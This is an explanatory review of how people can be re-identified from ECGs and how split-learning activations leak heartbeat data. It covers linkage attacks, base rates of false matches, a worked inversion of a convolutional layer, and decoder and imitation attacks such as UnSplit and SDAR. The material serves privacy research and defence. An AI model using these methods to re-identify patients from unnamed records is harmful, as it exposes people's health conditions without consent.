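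Illness also makes recognition harder. In sets of 100 ECGs, Macierzanka and colleagues' model recognised 89.4% of patients whose ECGs were normal, 73.0% of those with atrial fibrillation, 66.7% of those with right bundle branch block and 64.6% of those with left bundle branch block. Bundle branch block may reduce recognition more than atrial fibrillation because it distorts the shape of the QRS complex, which Ki and colleagues report carries most of the information about identity. Atrial fibrillation mainly affects the rhythm and the P wave.

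An illness that begins between two ECG recordings makes a person harder to recognise than one present in both. When only one of a patient's two ECGs showed left bundle branch block, Mangold and colleagues' model recognised the pair as the same person's in 61% of cases. When both ECGs showed the same disease, it did so in at least 88% of cases, whichever disease it was. A patient with a stable heart condition is therefore still fairly easy to recognise.

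A changing heart is harder to recognise, so the distance between two of a person's ECGs is itself health information. Macierzanka and colleagues studied 98,175 pairs of ECGs, recorded about six months apart, from 9,385 patients. Each standard deviation increase in distance was associated with a 22% higher rate of death after adjustment for age and sex, or 13% when both ECGs came from outpatient visits. Distance added information even to the predictions of a model designed to forecast death. A company that kept only similarity scores to check who was wearing a watch could therefore learn from them that a customer's health was getting worse.

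Exercise changes a person's ECG within minutes. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) used ECGs from 1,651 adults who took cycling tests at a hospital in Marseille. Their average heart rate rose from 85 beats per minute at rest to 136 at peak effort. For 64 people who were not in the training data, the model's equal error rate was 1.7% when it compared rest with peak effort in the same test. It was 7.8% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 10.7%) when the two recordings came from different tests, typically about a year apart.

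Earlier studies found exercise much more disruptive. Thiebaud and colleagues cite one in which accuracy was 99.7% when both recordings were taken at rest, but 17.5% when the model had to match a resting recording with one taken during exercise. They think the earlier studies' small datasets may explain the difference. They also trained their model on recordings from every stage of exercise, which probably helped.

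### Why older studies came close to 100%

The thesis *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) lists 125 methods for recognising people from their ECGs. The first, from around 2000, identified all 20 people in its test. Results near 99% have been common since, but a small test is much easier than a search through a hospital archive. With 20 people, guessing succeeds one time in 20, and few of the 19 others are likely to have a similar heart. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition*, still used small galleries of 58, 19 and 13 people, and even with so few people, their best equal error rates ranged from 2.4% to 14.9%, depending on the dataset.

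Many older studies also took both recordings from the same session. The electrodes then stay in the same places and the person's posture and condition barely change, so a model can match the session instead of the heart. Error rates rise when the recordings come from different days:

| Study | People in the dataset | Gap between sessions | Equal or reported error, one session | Error across sessions |
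|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melzi and colleagues | 113 with two sessions | 4 days (median) | 0.14% | 2.06% |
| Samarin and Sannella | 55 | 4 months | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Thiebaud and colleagues | 128 with two or more sessions | 346 days (median) | 1.0% | 5.6% |

The first row comes from *ECG biometric recognition* (Melzi, Tolosana Moranchel and Vera Rodríguez), which tested a model on PTB, a public collection of twelve-lead ECGs. A gap of a few days multiplied the error by about 15. *A Key to Your Heart* (Samarin and Sannella, 2019) used a consumer ECG monitor.

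Thiebaud and colleagues first trained a network that read eight leads together. Its equal error rate was 1.7% within a session and 16.4% across sessions, which was worse than using a single lead. When they instead trained a separate network for each lead and averaged the scores, the error across sessions fell to 5.6%. They attribute the difference to the joint network having learned how the electrodes were arranged, which affects how the leads relate to each other and changes between visits.

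Some studies report recognition rates of 99% or more across recording sessions, but Thiebaud and colleagues note that the networks had been trained on an earlier session from the same people. These results are relevant to an employer that enrols its staff in an ECG-based entry system, but they do not show how well a model would recognise people whose ECGs were not in its training data.

### Absent people, other hospitals and smartwatches

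The rank-1 figures above all come from closed-set tests, in which the person is always in the gallery. The model always returns its closest match, so a search for someone who is not in the gallery would return a stranger. An intruder usually does not know whether the person is in the data, and so needs a rule for rejecting poor matches. The certainty cut-off is a start, but Macierzanka and colleagues set and tested it only on searches for people who were in the gallery.

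The large studies also matched ECGs within one hospital or hospital group. Scagnetto's model came from Italy, but it compared Boston ECGs only with other Boston ECGs, and Atlanta ECGs only with other Atlanta ECGs. Someone using one hospital's named ECGs to identify people in another's unnamed ones would have to deal with differences in machines and signal processing. Mangold and colleagues, whose recordings all came from the same brands of equipment, say this kind of matching needs more study.

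None of these studies matched a smartwatch recording to a hospital ECG. Mangold and colleagues came closest in purpose, because they wanted to check that recordings sent in from watches belonged to the right patient. Their single-lead model had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.97 for twelve leads. They matched the pairs from different patients for sex and age decade, which made the test harder. But they took the single lead, lead I (the voltage between the two arms), from hospital ECGs recorded by clinic staff.

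Thiebaud and colleagues also applied their hospital-trained model to ECGs recorded from people's fingers. The equal error rate was 3.9% for 63 people recorded about three months apart, and 10.0% for 78 people recorded about four years apart. These tests compared finger recordings only with other finger recordings, so they did not measure how well the model matches recordings from different kinds of device.

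Recognising a person across watch and hospital ECGs may be difficult. Jang and Lee trained a model to detect weak heart pumping from lead I of hospital ECGs and found that it worked less well on recordings from Apple and Samsung Galaxy watches. Recognition is a different task, however, and a model trained on pairs of watch and hospital recordings might learn to ignore differences between the devices. To test this, researchers would need both kinds of recording from the same few thousand people, made months apart.

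## How an unnamed ECG can be linked to a name

A model can recognise that two ECGs come from the same person without revealing who that person is. For example, a match between records 212 and 4,871 in a research dataset shows that one patient had two recordings, but not the patient's name. Re-identification means linking a record to a real person's identity. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2022) write in *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies*, a review of 72 studies, that "merely matching data does not constitute re-identification".

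Hallaj and colleagues use the term "pseudo-reidentification" for recognition without a name. They apply the term to the ECG recognition studies they reviewed, which reported accuracies of 91% or more. All of those studies used public databases that contain no identifying information.

Matching two records from the same patient can help an attacker even if neither contains a name. *Global healthcare fairness* (Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model that could detect whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, even when taken years apart. An attacker could use such a match to link an X-ray to a second dataset whose owner had removed identifying details less carefully. Matching ECGs could similarly combine a patient's age and diagnosis from one dataset with the hospital and visit date from another.

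### What an attacker needs

In a linkage attack, someone re-identifies an unnamed record by matching it with a named record from another source. With ECGs, the attacker needs four things:

1. a named ECG from the person, perhaps from a hospital archive, a watch company's files or a set of stolen records;
2. a set of unnamed records that includes the same person;
3. a model that can match the two ECGs and rule out everyone else in the set;
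4. something new to learn from the matched record.

Chikwetu and colleagues imagine an employee who has HIV and has not told their employer. The employee joins a stroke study, which later shares its data without names. If the employer has named recordings of the employee, it can look for a match in the study data and learn that they have HIV. Macierzanka and colleagues point out that a match in a research database could also expose a person's genetic data.

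Few people have all four. Most outsiders have no named ECG. A hospital has thousands, but it usually already knows about its patients' heart disease, so it would gain most from a dataset that contains other kinds of information. In plain split learning, the server receives the activations and diagnosis for each heartbeat, so an operator with a store of named ECGs could link diagnoses to names if the activations retain enough of the heartbeat to match.

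Organisations that publish ECGs can make an attack less rewarding. Hallaj and colleagues describe AI-READI, a US diabetes study that shares ECGs along with retinal images, glucose readings and cognitive tests. Its public version leaves out sex, race, medications, postcodes and health records. Users must prove who they are and accept a licence that bans re-identification, and a watermark in each file lets the study trace a leak. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, who could estimate sex from the ECG. The November 2024 release covered 1,067 people, close to the size at which Macierzanka and colleagues thought a dataset might be vulnerable.

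### The motivated intruder test

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, recommends the motivated intruder test as a starting point for judging how easily someone could identify people in a dataset. The tester considers what an intruder who wanted to identify someone could achieve, or acts as that intruder. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the ICO assumes that the intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and will question people who know something about the patient.

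*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this kind on real patients, though without ECGs. An independent team used an anonymised report of an eye-drop trial to try to identify 500 US participants. The team searched death records, Facebook and Reddit, and considered other sources such as voter registers and freedom-of-information requests. After 145 hours it had six suspected matches, all with low confidence.

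A suspected match may also be wrong. Branson and colleagues could not check theirs because the drug company did not know the participants' names. In earlier studies where someone checked, only 23% of suspected matches were correct on average. An attacker trying to identify an ECG would have the same difficulty checking a match, unless the matched record contained a fact the attacker already knew, such as the date of an operation.

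Macierzanka and colleagues' simulated test left out most of this work, because the intruder started with a named ECG and searched a set that always included that person's ECGs. The intruder was also unusually capable. Branson and colleagues note that the ICO's intruder should have no specialist knowledge, whereas training a recognition model takes expertise and a large collection of ECGs. These requirements would matter less if someone published a good model that anyone could run.

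### Two published attacks

In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who does not know which people are in a dataset. They pooled five public ECG collections and cut the recordings into segments of about eight seconds. The attacker trains a network on segments from known people. For each new segment, the network gives every known person a probability. The attacker names the most likely person, or answers "unknown" if that person's probability is below a cut-off.

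Wang and colleagues highlight an accuracy of 85%, but accuracy was 74% in the setting they call realistic, where the attacker only partly knows who is in the data. It was 86% when the attacker could train on the whole public dataset, which they describe as an unrealistic upper bound.

At the preferred cut-off, the attack misclassified 15.6% of unknown people as known and 12.8% of known people as unknown. These figures are doubtful because both error rates fell by more than half as the cut-off rose from 0.01 to 0.05. With a fixed model, a higher cut-off can only make "unknown" answers more frequent, so the share of known people missed should have risen or stayed the same. The paper also reports the two rates as 12% and 18% elsewhere. The number of participants is uncertain too, since the text gives 109 but the five collections add up to 106.

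A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues sampled the attacker's named ECGs from the public dataset itself, so the training and test segments for a known person come from the same source data. The MIT-BIH database supplied 47 of the people and has 48 recordings, so at most one person can have a second recording. For anyone else in that database, the attacker must have trained and tested on parts of the same half-hour recording.

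The network could therefore be matching features of the recording session instead of the patient's heart, as in many older recognition studies. It may also have learned to tell the five collections apart, because they came from different equipment and patients with different illnesses. Recognising that a segment came from the smallest collection would leave only seven candidates.

The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who has part of a recording can often find another part of it. That could matter if a company leaked a named copy of a recording that researchers had published without a name, although comparing the two files directly might be enough to match them. In most linkage attacks, the named and unnamed ECGs would come from different days and often from different machines. Error rates are several times higher when recordings come from different sessions, and Wang and colleagues'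 accuracy figures do not include that effect.

Wang, Kanduri and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with 223 people in *ECG Unveiled*. They trained simple models on the first 80% of each person's data and tested them on the last 20%. The models used measurements such as the difference in height between the peaks of a heartbeat, and identified the right person 81.9% of the time.

*ECG de-anonymization* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025) reports a more accurate attack that combines a convolutional network with measurements specific to ECGs. On MIT-BIH, it matched 97.22% of cases correctly on average and nearly 100% at best. Results were consistent on two other public collections, ECG-ID and MIMIC-IV. As in any linkage attack, the attacker must already have ECG data from the person to compare with the released records.

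Aguelal and Palmieri compare their result with a previous best of 81.9%, the same figure Wang and colleagues obtained in 2024. If they mean that study, the improvement is partly due to an easier task, since MIT-BIH has only 47 people instead of 223. The shortage of second recordings in MIT-BIH also affects the result, because any method that matches people in that database to themselves is almost always matching two parts of one recording. The rate of correct matches also does not measure how often an attack would name the wrong person when the right one is absent.

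Published results may also overstate how well attacks work in general. Aguelal and Palmieri surveyed 17 practical attacks on health data in *De-Anonymization of Health Data* and found that success commonly falls as datasets grow. They also warn that researchers under-report failed attempts.

### Why most matches could be wrong

Suppose an attacker has one named ECG and searches 10,000 unnamed records, each from a different person. The model accepts 82% of pairs from the same person and one in 1,000 pairs from different people. The attacker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the person is in the set. The expected numbers of matches are

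false matches: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

true matches: 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082.

Only about one match in 123 would be right. The model is fairly accurate, but even a small error rate produces many false matches over 10,000 comparisons, and at most one match can be correct.

Knowing the person's sex and age makes a match much more likely to be right. If half the people in the set have the same sex and a fifth of those are in the same ten-year age group, 1,000 candidates remain. The attacker can then expect one false match and, as before, 0.082 true matches, so about one match in 13 would be right. The table shows what happens if the attacker also has a better model or knows that the person took part.

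| Records searched | False acceptance rate | Chance the person is present | False matches expected | True matches expected | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.082 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 (same sex and decade) | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.082 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 (same sex and decade) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.082 | 45% |
| 1,000 (same sex and decade) | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 89% |

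The three rows limited to the same sex and decade slightly understate how often the model would confuse people, because people of the same sex and similar age have more similar ECGs. The effect seems to be small, since Macierzanka and colleagues' success rate in sets of 10,000 narrowed in this way was 60.6%, close to the 62.6% in unfiltered sets of 1,000. The lower false acceptance rate, one in 10,000, is also achievable, at least within one hospital group. At that rate, Scagnetto's first model accepted 82.0% of genuine pairs among patients in Trieste.

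In Macierzanka and colleagues' tests, the person searched for was always present, and 28.9% of searches in sets of 1,000 passed the certainty cut-off. The cut-off might help an attacker less when some people are absent. Suppose that 3% of searches for absent people also passed, and that an attacker searched for 1,000 people, of whom 100 were present. About 29 searches for present people and 27 for absent people would pass, so nearly half of the matches that looked certain would be wrong.

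The greatest danger comes from someone who knows that a particular person is in the data. A colleague may have heard that the person took part in the study, or the person may have posted about it. A hospital that contributed to a dataset may know which of its patients are in it.

### Has anyone done this outside research?

There appears to be no documented case of anyone outside research using an ECG to identify the person in an unnamed record. Seastedt and colleagues searched more than 10,000 US media outlets for reports of re-identification between September 2016 and September 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data.

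This is limited reassurance because the search covered one country and ended before the large ECG recognition studies of 2024 to 2026 appeared. An insurer or employer that matched ECGs would also have good reason not to disclose it.

People outside research have re-identified other kinds of health record. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a national broadcaster in Canada obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions, compared it with published obituaries, and identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a particular drug. The broadcaster contacted her family and ran a story about the drug. It needed no special software because obituaries are public and include names, whereas named ECGs are much harder to obtain.

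Criminals usually find it easier to steal named records than to identify unnamed ones. Seastedt and colleagues found that hacking accounted for 72% of the large health data breaches reported to the US government over two years. However, a stolen hospital archive could contain named ECGs, which would give an attacker the reference recordings needed to search for the same patients in datasets published without names.

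## How much of a heartbeat remains in the activations that split learning sends

In the heartbeat network, some of the channels the client sends to the server keep most of the beat's visible shape. It is less certain that they keep what distinguishes one person's heartbeat from another's.

### Leakage and reconstruction

Leakage means that the activations depend statistically on the input. If X is a heartbeat and A the activations that the client computes from it, nothing leaks when

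P(X | A) = P(X),

that is, when seeing the activations does not change the probability of any heartbeat. The client computes A from X by a fixed rule, so this could hold only if the client sent the same numbers for every beat, and the server could not classify anything from those. Every working split network therefore leaks something. What matters is how much it leaks and about what.

To reconstruct a heartbeat, an attacker applies a procedure g to the activations A and obtains an estimate g(A). The attack succeeds to the extent that the estimate is close to the real beat. Leakage can do harm even when the attacker can't reconstruct the beat. For example, a server might be able to tell from the activations that a patient has left bundle branch block.

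### A channel beside its heartbeat

In a 2020 study, Abuadbba and colleagues were the first to test split learning on time series. They confirmed on 26,490 heartbeats that splitting the network left its 98.9% accuracy unchanged. They then plotted the activation channels next to the heartbeats that produced them, a test they called visual invertibility. Some channels followed the heartbeat so closely that anyone who plotted them would see its shape.

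Later studies of simpler versions of the network found the same. Khan and colleagues plotted a channel with "exceedingly similar patterns" to the input. In *Split Without a Leak*, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) divided a set of 256 activations into eight chunks of 32 and found that three looked very similar to the patient's data. Their network classified only about 88% of test beats correctly, and they suggested a more accurate one could leak more. This is a guess, since a better-trained network might also learn to discard details it does not need.

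Plots alone are weak evidence because researchers choose which channels and beats to show, so Abuadbba and colleagues also used two numerical measures.

### Distance correlation and dynamic time warping

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced distance correlation because ordinary correlation can be zero for quantities that depend on each other. To compare a beat x with a channel y of the same length (after resampling if necessary), the calculation goes like this:

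1. For every pair of moments k and l, take the difference between the beat's values, a(k,l) = |x(k) − x(l)|. Do the same for the channel to get b(k,l).
2. Centre each table of differences: A(k,l) = a(k,l) − mean of row k − mean of column l + mean of the whole table. B(k,l) comes from b(k,l) in the same way.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products, and rescale:

R² = Σ A·B / √(Σ A² · Σ B²).

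The distance correlation, R, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a signal has the values −1, 0, 1 and a channel has the values 1, 0, 1. The channel is the square of the signal, but their ordinary correlation is zero. The sums are Σ A·B = 8/9, Σ A² = 40/9 and Σ B² = 16/9, which give R² ≈ 0.32 and R ≈ 0.56. If R is exactly 1, the channel is the beat multiplied by a constant and shifted up or down, and it is upside down if the constant is negative. Anyone who knew the multiplier and the shift could recover the beat.

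Dynamic time warping measures how well two series match when one may be stretched or compressed in time. It fills in a table of running costs,

D(i,j) = |x(i) − y(j)| + min[D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1)],

and the last entry is the distance between the series. Lower values mean greater similarity. Compare 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 with the same peak one step later: 0, 0, 1, 3, 1. Point by point, the differences add up to 6. Dynamic time warping lines up the peaks and leaves a distance of only 1, because the final 0 has to match a 1. This suits activations, since a layer may delay or shorten a heartbeat without changing its shape much.

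After two convolutional layers, the channel most like the input had a distance correlation of 0.89 with it. After three layers it was 0.86, so the third layer removed little of the resemblance. Putting more layers before the split and adding noise reduced the resemblance further, but also lowered the model's accuracy.

### Why a shallow network keeps the shape

A convolutional layer keeps the signal in order, because each output depends on a short stretch of the beat and the next output depends on the stretch beside it. In the heartbeat network, filters of seven and five weights alternate with two steps that each halve the signal's length. Each number the client sends therefore depends on at most 18 of the beat's 128 samples, or about 0.08 seconds.

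Many simple filters also produce a recognisable copy. If all the weights are positive, the output is a smoothed version of the input. The leaky ReLU, the non-linear function used here, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.01. Because the researchers rescaled each beat to lie between 0 and 1, a smoothed beat passes through this function unchanged, unless the layer also subtracts a constant. With 16 filters in each layer, it is unsurprising that some behave roughly this way. Training rewards only correct classification and does not penalise the network for preserving the shape of the beat.

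### Solving a small layer backwards

A small example shows how someone who knows the filter can recover the input. Take a signal of six samples,

x = 1, 2, 9, 0, 3, 2,

and a filter with the weights 1, −2 and 1. Add two zeros at the end of the signal so that there are six outputs. The first is 1·1 − 2·2 + 1·9 = 6, and all six are

z = 6, −16, 12, −4, −1, 2.

With a constant of 0.01, the leaky ReLU turns these into the activations that the client sends:

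6, −0.16, 12, −0.04, −0.01, 2.

The server divides the negative numbers by 0.01 to get z back. It then works from the end, where the added zeros leave only one unknown at a time:

- x(6) = 2
- x(5) = −1 + 2·2 = 3
- x(4) = −4 + 2·3 − 2 = 0
- x(3) = 12 + 2·0 − 3 = 9
- x(2) = −16 + 2·9 − 0 = 2
- x(1) = 6 + 2·2 − 9 = 1

The recovery is exact. It would fail with an ordinary ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, because the server would learn that three of the six sums were zero or less but not their values.

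**Pooling** removes information that the leaky ReLU keeps. Max pooling, which halves the length of the signal in the heartbeat network, keeps only the larger number of each neighbouring pair. In the example, the client would send only 6, 12 and 2. The signal 3, 3, 9, 0, 3, 2 produces the same three numbers, and so does 33, 18, 9, 0, 3, 2. The server can no longer be certain of the input, but it can rule out signals that do not look like heartbeats. Each additional filter would also help the server by supplying another three numbers, although it would still not know which number in each pair had been kept.

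**Unknown weights** are another obstacle to recovering the signal. In ordinary split learning the server does not have the client's filters, so the example has nine unknowns (six samples and three weights) but only six equations. Doubling the signal and halving the weights would give the same activations. More beats alone do not determine the signal, because each adds six equations and six new unknowns.

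The server can still test guesses about the weights against known properties of heartbeats. If it wrongly assumed the weights 1, 0 and 0, it would recover 6, −16, 12, −4, −1, 2, which it could reject because the rescaled beats have no negative values. Practical attacks on unknown client layers use the same kind of prior knowledge on a larger scale.

### More numbers out than in

The client in the heartbeat network sends more numbers than it takes in. Pooling shortens each channel from 128 values to 32, but there are 16 channels, so the client sends 512 values.

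| Network | Numbers in the input | Numbers sent | Sent per input number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single beat, 16 channels | 128 | 512 | 4 |
| Single beat, 8 channels | 128 | 256 | 2 |
| Ten-second twelve-lead ECG, 8 channels | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0.17 |

Khan and colleagues tested the third network on PTB-XL. Its activations resembled the input less than those of the single-beat networks, although similar patterns were still visible. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the small network and short training, and said they would need better networks before drawing conclusions. Another possible reason is that each filter in the first layer adds signals from all twelve leads, so a channel need not look like any one of them. The sixfold reduction in size may matter too.

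Counting the numbers sent does not measure privacy. The 512 numbers may largely repeat each other, and even a small set can be revealing. Patlatzoglou and colleagues could estimate a patient's age and sex from a beat compressed to 80 numbers. But the client's output in the heartbeat network is four times larger than its input, so we can't argue that the client's layers must have discarded information because their output is smaller.

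### The diagnosis travels with the beat

In the basic protocol, the client sends the server each training beat's label, here a diagnosis, so the server does not need to infer it. Making the activations impossible to invert would not protect these labels. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, treats labels and inputs as separate kinds of private information.

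When a hospital uses the trained network on a new patient, it has no label to send. The server computes the diagnosis itself, and will usually get it right if the network is accurate.

The U-shaped variant keeps the true labels at the hospital, but it does not always hide the prediction from the server. In Khan and colleagues' unencrypted version, the server's only layer produces the five class scores. Softmax does not change their order, so the highest score already gives the network's diagnosis. That diagnosis was correct for 88.06% or 92.84% of test beats, depending on the number of channels. The server would still need to know which condition each score represents.

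### What a high score can miss

A high distance correlation does not prove that a channel can identify a patient. Suppose the client discarded each heartbeat and sent the same average heartbeat for everyone. The average would reveal nothing about the patient, but it would probably still score high when compared moment by moment with the patient's beat, because Abuadbba and colleagues cut every beat so that the R peak falls in the same place. To find out how much of the 0.89 correlation is specific to the patient, researchers could compare each channel with other patients' beats as well as with the beat it came from.

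Distance correlation can also compare whole records instead of moments within them. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (2022) describes a version that compares the distances between records' activations in a batch with the distances between their labels. With inputs in place of labels, this version would give the constant average heartbeat a score of zero, because the distances between its copies are zero. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The batch formula also leaves out the final square root, so a value of 0.89 would appear as 0.79.

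A channel that follows the individual beat may still lose the part that identifies the person, which Ki and colleagues locate mostly in the shape of the QRS complex. It could reproduce the position and height of the spike, which would raise its score, but blur the small notches and slopes that distinguish one patient from another.

However, recognition can still work after heavy compression, as it did when Scagnetto's model had only 13 measurements per ECG. Those measurements came from full hospital recordings, whereas the heartbeat network receives half a second from one channel, rescaled so that the beat's absolute height is lost.

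### What a low score can miss

An average over all channels can hide one that leaks badly. If one channel scored 0.89 and the other fifteen each scored 0.20, the average would be only 0.24, but the server receives every channel and can use the one that leaks the most.

Low scores in every channel would not be enough either. If a channel contained all the samples of a heartbeat in a fixed, shuffled order, both measures would compare the wrong moments and give low scores, but anyone who worked out the order could restore the beat perfectly. Convolutional layers do not shuffle signals like this, but the fully connected layers that follow them can.

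*Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) reports a more general demonstration with photographs of faces. The researchers trained a network f, together with a decoder that tries to recover the photograph, to minimise

distance correlation(x, f(x)) + 50 × reconstruction error.

The activations had a distance correlation as low as those of a network trained only to minimize it, yet the decoder could still recover the photographs. The researchers deliberately trained this network to defeat the measure. Training a network only to classify heartbeats does not reward that behavior. The result matters most when a dishonest server steers the client's training, because a hospital monitoring distance correlation could see a reassuringly low score while its data leaked.

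Similar doubts apply to a measure proposed for the EEG. In a 2024 study, Aziz and colleagues split a seizure-detection network between a headset and a server. They averaged six measures of difference between the raw signal and the activations, and found that deeper cuts scored as more private but required more computation on the headset. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) object that an attacker may find a person's attributes in activations that look nothing like the signal. They also point out that the score is relative, since each measure is divided by its highest value among the cuts tested. The best cut could therefore score well even if every cut leaked private information.

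Gomasta and colleagues instead trained attackers on the shared numbers and reported how often they succeeded. They reduced EEG recordings from 36 people to 17 features per time window, such as signal strength in different frequency bands. Although these features do not trace the waveform, an attacker could identify the person with a balanced accuracy (the average success rate across people) of 69.2%, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

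That result is for a small group of people for whom the attacker already had labelled data, and Gomasta and colleagues did not test recognition across sessions. Their results for other attributes were less stable. The attacker predicted which of three age groups a person belonged to with a balanced accuracy of 78.9%, but this was only 32.2%, about the same as guessing, when the same data were divided differently. Identification accuracy was still 71.8% with that division.

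### Has anyone recognised a person from ECG activations?

No published study appears to have tested a recognition model on the activations that an ECG network sends at its cut layer. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) describes earlier privacy research on body signals as mostly about re-identification and linkage from shared records. Abuadbba and colleagues' measurements concern the shape of the beat, and Gomasta and colleagues' EEG features did not come from a split network.

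The closest experiment, in *Unleashing the Tiger*, used faces. A server tried to identify 40 people from the activations of their photographs, ten per person. It steered the client's training and added a single layer with 40 outputs, and within a few training steps it was right every time. This shows that activations can reveal identity, but the group was small, and an honest-but-curious server would not steer the training.

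A fair test on ECGs would have to train the recognition model on activations, since a model trained on ordinary ECGs might fail simply because activations differ from its training data. Ki and colleagues similarly argue that anonymising ECGs with a fixed transformation cannot add information about identity, but an attacker who retrains on the transformed signals may recover whatever remains.

The test would also need recordings of the same people from different days, which the MIT-BIH database cannot supply. PTB-XL has 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients, so up to 2,952 patients have more than one. Researchers could use those patients' ECGs to measure how much less accurately people are recognized from the activations than from the raw ECG.

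## How recordings can be reconstructed from activations and gradients

In split learning, the server does not normally have the weights of the client's layers, so it cannot calculate the recording directly from the activations as in the six-sample example. It can still recover recordings by learning from examples how to map activations back to recordings, by building an imitation of the client's layers, or by sending false gradients that make those layers easy to invert. A federated server has all the network's weights, but the updates it receives combine information from many recordings.

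Researchers have tested nearly all of these attacks on photographs. Only one published experiment appears to have rebuilt ECGs from a network's output, and it did not involve split learning.

### A decoder trained on examples

A decoder is a network that takes activations and outputs an estimate of the recording that produced them. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) describes how an attacker builds one. The attacker collects inputs x together with the activations f(x) that the client's layers compute from them, and trains a decoder g to minimise a reconstruction error such as

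Σ ‖g(f(x)) − x‖².

The attacker then runs the decoder on activations from other people. The attacker never needs the client's weights, and the client cannot tell that the decoder is being trained.

The hard part is getting the pairs of recordings and activations, because an honest-but-curious server cannot run the client's layers. A dishonest hospital could supply the pairs if all the hospitals share the same layers. If the client's layers started from a published model, the server could also run that model itself, which would help at least until training changed the weights.

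Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, doubt that a server could find suitable training data, arguing that it knows nothing about the clients' private data and that if it already had similar data, privacy would be lost before the attack began. This argument is more convincing for private text than for ECGs. PTB-XL and the MIT-BIH database are public, and a server can use other people's recordings to train a decoder on the general shape of heartbeats without those recordings disclosing anything about the patient under attack.

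Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, trained a decoder to reconstruct ECGs from embeddings. They attacked four general-purpose ECG models, including ECGFounder, of the kind that companies offer as cloud services that take an ECG and return its embedding. The attacker sends the service a limited number of ECGs and uses the returned embeddings to train an imitation of the model. The attacker then uses the imitation to produce as many more pairs of ECGs and embeddings as the decoder needs for training.

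Lee and colleagues trained on PTB-XL and tested on a separate collection, CPSC2018. To see what the rebuilt ECGs retained, they ran the same disease classifiers on the originals and the reconstructions. In the best case, with 1,000 queries to a model called ST-MEM, the classifiers' AUC on the reconstructions was 99.6% of their AUC on the originals.

This shows that a compact embedding can reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone who never sees the ECG. The rebuilt ECG might not identify the patient, though, because a decoder that produced only a textbook example of each disease would also score well. The attack also relied on querying the model, and a server in split learning cannot ordinarily query the client's layers. However, activations from a network's first two layers probably retain more of the signal than an embedding from the end of a large model.

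### An imitation of the client's layers

*UnSplit* (2021) introduced an attack that needs no example data at all. The server starts with a random guess x̃ at the input and random weights θ for a copy of the client's layers. It then tries to reproduce the activations A that the client sent, by minimising

‖f(x̃; θ) − A‖².

The server adjusts its estimate of the input for a while with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights with the input fixed, and repeats. It must know how the client's layers are arranged. The client sees nothing unusual, because the server follows the protocol and does all the extra work on its own machines.

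The researchers tested UnSplit on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, with two layers on the client's side. Reconstructions were worse when the client's layers were untrained, with a mean squared error between 0.089 and 0.189, depending on the dataset.

Yao and Li found that UnSplit becomes less effective as the client runs more layers with more weights. Among language models, it worked only on GPT-2, with one of the model's main layers on the client, and only in the first training step, when the server still knew the published starting weights. The client's part of the heartbeat network is much smaller, with two convolutional layers and about 1,400 weights in total, so the server has much less to guess.

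Nobody appears to have run UnSplit on ECGs, although some papers give the impression that someone has. Yao and Li write that attacks such as UnSplit achieve good results in ECG classification, but they cite a 2020 study by Abuadbba and colleagues, which came out before UnSplit. Khan and colleagues cite the same study as showing that raw data "can be reconstructed" from the activations. Abuadbba and colleagues measured how much the activations resemble the heartbeat. The resemblance is good reason to expect that reconstruction would work, but they did not carry out attacks such as UnSplit.

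Other attacks use public data to build a better imitation. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents FORA, and *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) presents SDAR. In outline, the server passes public recordings through its imitation and compares the resulting activations with the client's. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets apart, and trains the imitation to make them indistinguishable. In SDAR, the imitation must also produce activations that the server's layers can classify correctly. Once the imitation is good enough, the server can use it to generate any number of pairs of recordings and activations, train a decoder on them and apply the decoder to the client's activations.

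FORA needs no prior knowledge of the client's model and no access to the client's raw data. SDAR has the clearer published result. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it rebuilt the client's images with a mean squared error below 0.025, even when the client ran the network up to the seventh split level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is below about 0.16 per value. SDAR did about as well in the U-shaped variant, where it also inferred labels the client had not shared. Cihangiroglu and colleagues single out SDAR when they call reconstruction by the server a critical risk.

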